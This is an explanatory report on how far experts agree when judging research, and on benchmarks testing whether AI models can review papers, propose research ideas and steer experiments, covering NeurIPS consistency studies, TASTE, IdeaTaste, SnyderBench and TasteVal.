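It can take decades to find out which research mattered, so conferences and funders rely on expert judgment. Experts make thousands of these judgments a year, some before anyone has run an experiment, so the judgments are an attractive source of data for training and testing AI systems. Their usefulness depends on how well experts agree and whether the judgments they agree on are correct.

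### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured agreement among its reviewers. In 2014, its program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

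The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if decisions that a committee marked as borderline don't count as disagreements.

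The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 papers for a talk or a special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This matters because a few papers account for much of the value of research. Co-authors who ranked their own joint papers also disagreed about a third of the time, so the reviewers' unfamiliarity with the work can't fully explain the committees' disagreement.

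Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 scores, which they had collected as program chairs. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality + reviewer's offset + personal opinion

The quality is the part of a score that all of a paper's reviewers share, the offset is how generous a reviewer is in general, and the personal opinion is whatever remains. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively, so even after correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

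Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the submissions had seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

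The near-zero figure probably understates the reviewers' skill. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes it to accepted papers all having fairly high scores, which leaves little variation to compare with citations. Reviewers also answered yes or no to whether a paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers those answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written, and that clear papers attract more citations.

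### What disagreement does to a test

If experts disagree, even a perfect machine can't match all their labels. Suppose two experts each pick the better of two proposals with probability a, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = a² + (1 − a)²

and therefore

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

A machine that always picked the better proposal would match one expert's labels only as often as that expert was right. It would score about 62% if experts agree with each other 53% of the time, 80% if they agree 68% of the time, and about 87% if they agree 77% of the time. A machine could therefore score above the experts' rate of agreement by making fewer mistakes than they do.

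Disagreement between experts does less harm in training than in testing, at least when there are many labels. Mistakes that differ from expert to expert partly cancel, so a model could end up with better judgment than the people who labelled its examples. But the model also learns any mistakes the experts share, and a test labelled by the same experts can't reveal this because it counts those mistakes as correct answers. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about peer review with the example of two committees that choose papers by their number of references, and so make decisions that are consistent but not correct.

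### A language model as reviewer

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The system includes an automated reviewer, a language model that judges papers using the NeurIPS review guidelines. The model reviews each paper five times. In each review, it scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score and a level of confidence, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The model then reads all five reviews and makes the final decision, as a human area chair would.

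Repeating the review reduces random variation but not a bias that all five reviews share. If the errors of any two reviews have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them leaves a fraction

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of the error variance. Five independent reviews would leave 20%, but with a correlation of 0.8 they would leave 84%.

Yamada and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. They report balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%. The reviewer scored 69% on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in the model's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which couldn't have been. The human figures in the table come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and show how well two committees' decisions matched.

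| Reviewer | Accepted papers it rejects | Rejected papers it accepts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 17% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people. Its balanced accuracy on the 2025 papers is the same as the human committee's, but the two make opposite kinds of error. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted half of the papers that ICLR rejected. The comparison is also rough, because the papers come from different conferences and ICLR accepted a larger share of its sample.

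A lenient reviewer is a poor filter when good papers are rare. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 10 of them deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the others, so 15% of the accepted papers would be good. The human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 others, so 24% would be good.

So far, conferences have used AI to supplement human reviews. At AAAI-26, a general AI conference, every one of the 22,977 papers under full review received one clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system wrote them all in less than a day. At ICLR 2025, an AI agent commented on reviewers' drafts, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. NeurIPS 2025 prohibited the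 use of language models for the core tasks of reviewing. In a survey, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. Even so, more than half of researchers use AI in peer review, often against guidance, according to a 2026 Nature news story cited in *AI for Auto-Research* (2026).

### Unsound plans and novel-sounding questions

A lab would waste less work if it caught bad ideas before running the experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a planned experiment would properly test its hypothesis. It uses 1,099 ICLR submissions whose reviewers agreed on whether the work was sound. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, and twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the plans.

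On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound plans, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound plans fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound plans fell to 36.2%. Balanced accuracy, calculated from these figures, was about 59% with the ordinary instruction and 58% with the strict one. The strict instruction made the models reject more plans but, on average, did not make them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. GPT-5.4, one of the better judges with the ordinary instruction, rejected every plan with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, with its balanced accuracy rising from about 63% to 69%.

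Some of the errors could come from the labels, because the ICLR reviewers had read the full papers and some may have given low soundness scores because of problems in the results. Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each plan, so these labels are noisy too.

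Models also seem to overvalue novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers and had models write their own from the same background literature. Judge models rated the generated questions as highly novel and preferred them to the papers' questions, especially when shown both together. Experts in the field preferred the papers' questions and found many of the generated ones narrow or too closely tied to a single source paper.

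The judges' win rates were biased towards the generated questions, because they compared the best of five with a single question from the authors. If all six were equally good and there were no ties, one of the five would win five times in six. The narrowness of the generated questions is harder to dismiss. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judge models about it explicitly, the models' answers matched the experts' views of which questions were non-obvious. The models could evidently recognize the flaw, but didn't take it into account when asked about novelty.

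A more favourable result comes from *IdeaScientist* (2026), in which two experts and several judge models scored 50 AI-generated proposals. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the best three judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. *IdeaScientist* treats these as comparable, but an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert and so easier to match. A third expert who resembled the first two would have an expected correlation with their average of

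0.56 / √((1 + 0.56)/2) ≈ 0.63.

The judges are slightly below that, although with 50 proposals the difference could be chance. *IdeaScientist* also found that some judges favour proposals from their own model family.

### The TASTE benchmark

The most careful attempt to get reliable labels for proposals is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study in AI safety, the field that tries to reduce risks from AI systems. *TASTE* started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated them, and the team added some of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

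Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1, a typical language-model idea, to 5, the level of a full-time safety researcher, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each question had two separate pairs, so Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preferences with those of two people who hadn't been in the same discussion.

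| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion raised agreement only when the researchers were highly confident, and the last two rows are based on only 58 and 18 comparisons. Averaging two discussion partners' scores from before they talked gave 57%, so the discussion itself probably helped.

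To get more comparisons, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. They kept a pair if one researcher had strong confidence in both judgments and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

The other researchers agreed with these labels 77% of the time. This figure is an estimate because often no one outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone had scored both, agreement was 83%. The filters used only the labelling researcher's scores and confidence, so they didn't guarantee that others would agree.

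The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and the average was about 52%. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 people chose between 92 pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort rose, which is harder to explain by chance, but the difference is only 11 pairs. The ranking of the models also depends on the instructions. Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when it gave its own. The gap between the experts and the average model is large enough to take seriously, but most of the differences among the models are too small.

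Baig and colleagues found that one cause of the models' errors is position bias, in which a model's answer depends on which proposal comes first. Swapping the order changed the stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate. Baig and colleagues average each model's answers over both orders to remove the bias. But if a model gives whichever proposal comes first a 70% chance, its average for both is 50%, so its answers still don't favor either proposal. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) cites earlier findings that judge models also respond to the scoring format and to signs of authority.

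The models also rely too much on the question that a proposal was written to answer. The researchers and the models were both told to judge the ideas rather than how well they answered the question, because every proposal answered its question well enough. But when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. With the question visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of those from the same question. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so these figures are imprecise. The habit is useful in an assistant and might come from training that rewards models for following instructions.

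Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, and Kimi K3 reached 66% this way. But the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a model could improve its score a lot by learning that person's preferences.

All the TASTE proposals came from the same model, which probably makes them harder to tell apart than a typical mix of submissions. The citation-trained judge that Tong and colleagues built did much better on ICLR papers, but those papers came from the two extremes of the review scores. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might occasionally be right.

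### Finding errors and judging worth

A paper can be free of errors and still not have been worth writing. A reader can usually see an error in the text and confirm it by redoing a calculation or checking a source. The work's value depends on what it could change and on what else the researchers could have done with their time, and much of that isn't in the paper.

The evidence that models make useful reviewers is mostly about finding errors. In the AAAI-26 survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The survey measured whether people found the reviews helpful, but didn't check whether the criticisms were correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at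 Scale* also tested the system directly and found that it detected scientific weaknesses much better than a simpler AI reviewer, but that doesn't show how it compares with people.

Models that can find a proposal's faults may still judge it poorly overall. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) examined models' judgments of 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated for novelty. The models' reasons closely resembled those of experts, but their scores often differed from the experts' and clustered in the middle of the scale. TASTE shows a similar mismatch. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the models' answers correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51. For four of the five models, however, these answers had almost no correlation with the model's own choices, and for the fifth the correlation was negative. The models' choices instead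 followed their views of importance, which barely matched the researchers' choices. At least some of the models' trouble therefore seems to be in weighing considerations they can already identify.

Asking a model to rate novelty, importance and feasibility separately might help with this. A developer could then work out from many human choices how much weight each score deserves. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that human reviewers also give separate scores, for clarity, rigour, significance and originality. A judge that responds mainly to good writing would be especially unsuited to assessing AI-generated proposals. For *IdeaTaste*, experts compared such proposals with published papers without knowing which were which. They found that the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

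There is less evidence that models can judge whether work is worth doing, and human judgments of this are a weak standard to test them against. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements between their researchers by cause. About 37% came from misreading, confusing text, unclear questions or ignorance of earlier work, which more time and better information could reduce. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize, and experiments could settle many of those. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and more data about the proposals wouldn't settle which weights are right.

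## Proposing problems and ideas

AI systems now propose research problems as well as judge them, and several studies have compared their proposals with the problems that people choose.

### How a model writes a proposal

*IdeaTaste*, the benchmark by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, uses a simple version of the usual routine. An agent receives the definition of a research area and a search engine that shows only the titles and abstracts of the area's papers. It has 20 steps, each of which it can use to write a plan, search, pin papers so that they stay in view, revise a draft, condense its notes or submit. Its instructions are to commit to a hypothesis within the first few steps, then look for evidence against it, and to move to a different gap if the literature already contains the idea. In the final proposal, the agent has to name the closest papers and explain what the proposal adds to them.

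Other systems do more to critique ideas. Co-Scientist has a team of agents refine each hypothesis, and CycleResearcher adds an automated reviewer. A developer can also have one model write many proposals and a judge model rank them. The developer can then use the rankings in training, as Tong and colleagues did with their citation-trained generator. These methods all compare an idea with existing text or a model's judgment, so they can't show whether the idea works.

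### Ideas before and after execution

The early evidence was encouraging. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to write new ideas and to review ideas from humans and a language model without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible but more novel, and a difference in novelty that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

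In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned the ideas to 43 expert researchers to carry out, so nobody could pick a favourite and work harder on it. Each expert spent over 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The advantage of the model's ideas shrank, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

Reviewers saw a description of each project for the first rating and its results for the second. An idea can sound new because nobody has tried it, and people may have avoided it because it was unlikely to work. The size of the reversal is uncertain because there were only 43 projects, and the model is at least two generations out of date. But the warning about judging ideas on paper still applies, since few later studies have carried out the ideas they rated. This study took more than 4,300 hours of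 expert work.

### Proposals against a year of papers

*IdeaTaste* avoids the cost by comparing proposals with what researchers did next. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas (machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research). Zhong and colleagues also collected 11,566 papers that appeared in those areas between January and August 2026. The main comparison used groups of 300 proposals that shared a model, an area and a set of instructions.

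One score compares reading. For a proposal and a 2026 paper, it takes the overlap between the earlier papers they cite:

J = (number of papers both cite) / (number of papers either cites)

If each cites 20 papers and they have 8 in common, J is 8/32, or 0.25. Let a be the average J between each proposal and its closest 2026 paper, and b the average J between each 2026 paper and its closest proposal. The citation-matching score is

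2ab / (a + b).

A population that imitates one small part of a field might have an a of 0.20 but a b of 0.02, and would score only 0.036.

The other score compares ideas. A language model reduces every abstract to five elements: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and marks which elements it shares with at least one of them. Rarer matches count for more. Each element has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that element. In automated research, 38.3% of the 2026 papers match another on motivation and 4.5% on approach, so the weights are about 1.4 and 4.5.

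Zhong and colleagues also score the 2026 papers against one another to measure the human level. The models reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no population reached half of it on either. The human level is low because most papers have no close counterpart. On ideas, it ranges from 10.5% to 13.9% depending on the area, while the models averaged about 2%.

People had an advantage in this comparison. An author who finished a paper in August 2026 could have read work from February, while the agents could only read work up to December. Some 2026 papers probably also resemble each other because the same group wrote them. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat the human level as a record of where research went rather than a score achieved under the same conditions. There were also far more papers than proposals in a population, which gave the papers more chances of a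 match. To check this, they had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, 3.8 to 17 times the usual number. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

Extra information didn't help much either. Some agents received a research topic, some could read other agents' proposals, and some got a map of the area showing which tasks and methods were most common in 2025. The agents with the map had the worst citation matching in 19 of 24 settings. The models also didn't seem to benefit from having seen the answers in training. The two older models, which can't have read any 2026 paper, matched more ideas than the four newer ones. However, most of the six models are small or cheap, and none is a flagship such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

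### Where the proposals differ

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models find the directions a community works on but not its concrete approaches. They labelled papers and proposals in automated research by task, such as equation discovery, and by method, such as multi-agent systems. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given topics and access to its peers' proposals, it covered most of the tasks and most of the methods that people used, but only about half of the combinations of task and method, weighted by how often people used them.

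One example concerns models that consist of many component networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Fetching experts that aren't in fast memory is slow. A 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. The benchmark counts this proposal as a miss, although it might work just as well.

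The scores for separate elements only partly support the conclusion. The table shows the share of 2026 papers in automated research that matched another of the papers or a proposal that either of two models wrote on an assigned topic.

| Element | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
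| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 18% of the human level on problems and 10% on approaches, while Llama 4 Scout reached 28% and 35%. DeepSeek's proposals covered the broad topics, but both models missed most of the specific problems that people worked on, so finding a broad direction is a much weaker achievement than choosing a specific problem.

### Is it a fault to differ?

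A low matching score doesn't necessarily mean bad taste. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit. Communities also choose conservatively, as Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues found in biomedicine. And a system that proposed what researchers were already going to do would add little beyond speed.

Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than the other five models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, so matching more ideas doesn't always mean better proposals. Perhaps vague proposals overlap with more papers.

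The best evidence that the differences are a weakness comes from a blinded review in which eleven researchers with reviewing experience rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers. Each proposal and paper received two reviews. Half of the proposals overlapped with a 2026 paper. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Criterion | 2026 papers | Proposals with a match | Proposals without a match |
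|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues infer that proposals without a match are mostly weaker ideas, not opportunities that people overlooked. The reviewers did expect these proposals to succeed less often, but rated them only about one point lower overall than the matching ones, a very small difference with 48 documents in each group. The average rating is also weak evidence about overlooked opportunities, because one excellent idea among 48 poor ones could be worth more than all the rest.

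The gap between proposals and papers probably looks larger than it is. Reviewers saw each paper's abstract, and abstracts usually mention results, so reviewers could easily expect those projects to succeed. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. Even so, the 16 proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution.

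### A narrower range

Proposals can be reasonable individually and still be too alike. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to each one's idea. They then asked nine models to propose a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

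Most of the difference came from the models' tendency to combine existing work. Connecting separate lines of work was the goal of 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. People more often replaced a component that didn't work well, or separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. Even for the model closest to people, about 35% of ideas would have needed a different kind of motivation to match the human distribution.

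Chen and colleagues measured variety with normalized entropy:

H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i. H is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over all seven categories and 0 if they are all in one. For motivations, H was 0.93 for people and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models.

Neither better information nor more reasoning widened the range of the models' ideas. When two of the models worked from summaries of the full papers, their ideas moved further from the human distribution. Extended reasoning had the same effect, and in the small model Qwen3-8B it raised the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1%. Poor writing and vagueness don't fully explain the problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more specific than the human papers about what was holding a field back, but it still favoured connecting ideas.

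The task may have encouraged this, since someone who is given six abstracts and asked to find a gap across them will naturally think of connecting them. The human authors had no such assignment. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but those presumably also supplied a handful of papers. Comparing one model with thousands of authors is also unfair, because a single researcher's ideas would be less varied too. Pooling the nine models wouldn't solve that problem, though, because they all share the preference. A lab that asked several models for ideas would get less variety than it expected, and its agents could end up working on the same projects.

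### SnyderBench

Hall and Myers evaluated the choice of a question separately from the design of the research. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder as examples of good taste. Doctoral candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Both groups judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

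Early models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, but such states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what the policy did. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, nearly all the new models did better than Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which something like an arbitrary rule or a very close election decides, almost at random, who is affected. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, puts the win rate of OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at 93%.

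The questions improved much less. According to 杨, no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons on questions, and Astra 6.1 and 6.2 did worse than some of the company's lesser models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder. With 19 models in the test, one such result could be luck, and the later Fable 5.2 didn't repeat it.

Hall and Myers doubt that the models had a clear standard to meet, because the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. They suggest that a good question may be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. But the graders didn't know who had written what, so a preference for human work could affect their choices only if they recognized the human-written questions. Random disagreement would push every model's win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why most models lost. The graders must have shared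 some preference, even if it was weak or came mainly from the AI graders. The graders might agree more if they talked, since Baig and colleagues found that discussion raised agreement among researchers who were confident in their judgments.

The design result has weaknesses too. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for showing cause and effect have risen since. He also had to find real data and finish the study, whereas a proposal can assume that the records exist and that the natural experiment is clean. Si and colleagues found that this kind of advantage can disappear when a proposal is carried out.

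### Choosing a question and designing its study

The two benchmarks from November 2026 seem to disagree. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding what to work on than at deciding how to work on it, while Hall and Myers find the opposite. Jaffe and Sherburn provide some support for Hall and Myers, because the best model they tested beat the human expert baseline at designing experiments for a fixed problem, and in their study the experiments were actually run.

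Much of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks score ideas. In IdeaTaste, an approach fails if it differs from the one people took, while SnyderBench's graders could prefer an unfamiliar design. IdeaTaste's broad directions are also much easier to get right than SnyderBench's specific questions, and the models in IdeaTaste did badly on specific problems too. Together, the results most likely mean that models can find an active area but often miss the questions within it that researchers consider worth asking. The best models can design a good study once they have a question.

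The models and fields differ too. SnyderBench's large gains in design came from frontier models, which IdeaTaste didn't test. Political economy also has a fairly short list of credible designs, which textbooks explain. In machine learning, the approach is often the discovery itself, so a model can't pick it from a list. TasteVal suggests that frontier models can cope with this when they can run experiments and respond to the results, but the agents in IdeaTaste had to commit to an approach without running any.

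In a more direct test, frontier models would propose approaches to the exact problem statements of new papers, and reviewers would compare them with the papers' own approaches, with the results removed from both.

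## Steering a research project once it is running

A proposal settles only the first few decisions of a project. Once results come in, a researcher has to choose the next experiment, interpret disappointing results, and decide whether to continue, change course or stop. The researcher with the Zulu data faced all these decisions when her one percent gain nearly vanished in a larger model.

Tests of how well AI systems make such decisions have produced very different results. The best models now outperform experts on fixed problems with a score to improve, but on open questions, agents have produced papers that experts rejected outright.

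### Replaying moments when a researcher went astray

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose a single next step in a research project, using real sessions from January to March 2026. In these sessions, its researchers and Claude had investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. Various Claude models read the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

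Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, which is about 17 more of the 129 moments. Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. A second researcher of equal skill would probably also win more than half of the comparisons at moments chosen this way.

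Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If a share p of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong, a model with these two win rates would win

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all comparisons. That is more than half only if at least 68% of the researchers' decisions are detours, which seems unlikely. But the 20% may make the models look worse than they are. A model that proposed the same good step as the researcher couldn't do better than the researcher, so some of its apparent losses may be ties.

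The judge also knew the outcome, which affects the comparison. It could see that the researcher's detour had failed, but not whether the model's proposal would have failed too, because nobody had carried it out. At the strong moments, the researcher had the advantage because the judge had seen the researcher's choice work. The 20% figure therefore shows that the judge doesn't always favor Claude, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias.

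The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. But the newer model's proposals may just be more persuasive to another Claude. The test also covers only one decision per session, and a model that makes good single decisions could still fail to keep a project on a productive course over a hundred of them.

### Whole projects with a fixed goal

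TasteVal tests a series of decisions and runs the resulting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test is the researcher, which describes experiments and interprets their results but can't write or run experiment code. The coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and reports the numbers without drawing conclusions. To enforce the split, one monitoring model rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the coder, and another rejects reports that contain research advice or reveal hidden test scores.

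Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The researcher sees a validation score after each submission, but the final score comes from separate test data.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, directing the same coder under the same budgets. They were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, which is a demanding standard because a model's result is its average over six runs.

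The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach a score / model's computing hours to reach the same score

The runs are compared at the final score of whichever ended lower, and that run counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's final result, reached after 40 hours, scores 1. If the model passes 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, the multiplier is the expert's time over the model's, 40/20, or 2. If the model instead ends at 0.6, a score the expert reached after 5 hours, the multiplier is 5/40, or 0.125.

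Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and a quarter on another average out to 1. They compare very weak and very strong models with a reference AI model closer to their level, then convert the result to the expert scale. The table shows some of the results, with per-run averages in the last two columns.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed | Experiments cancelled |
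|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Best experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 27.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

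Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that is clearly ahead of the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. They do not include chance variation in which experts took part and how well their attempts went. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The final score shows no such acceleration and has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

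The two measures can differ this much because progress slows late in a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model whose score is always 11% higher than the expert's reaches 1 after 20 hours, so a small lead in score gives it a multiplier of 2. This could also explain part of the acceleration, because steady gains in score save more and more computing time once models reach the flat part of the expert's curve. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the recent doubling time gets longer when they cut every run short, which fits this explanation. The saving in computing time is real, but it doesn't mean that models' results are improving five times as fast as before.

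Separating the researcher and coder roles doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, about the same as with the split.

### Noise and the decision to stop

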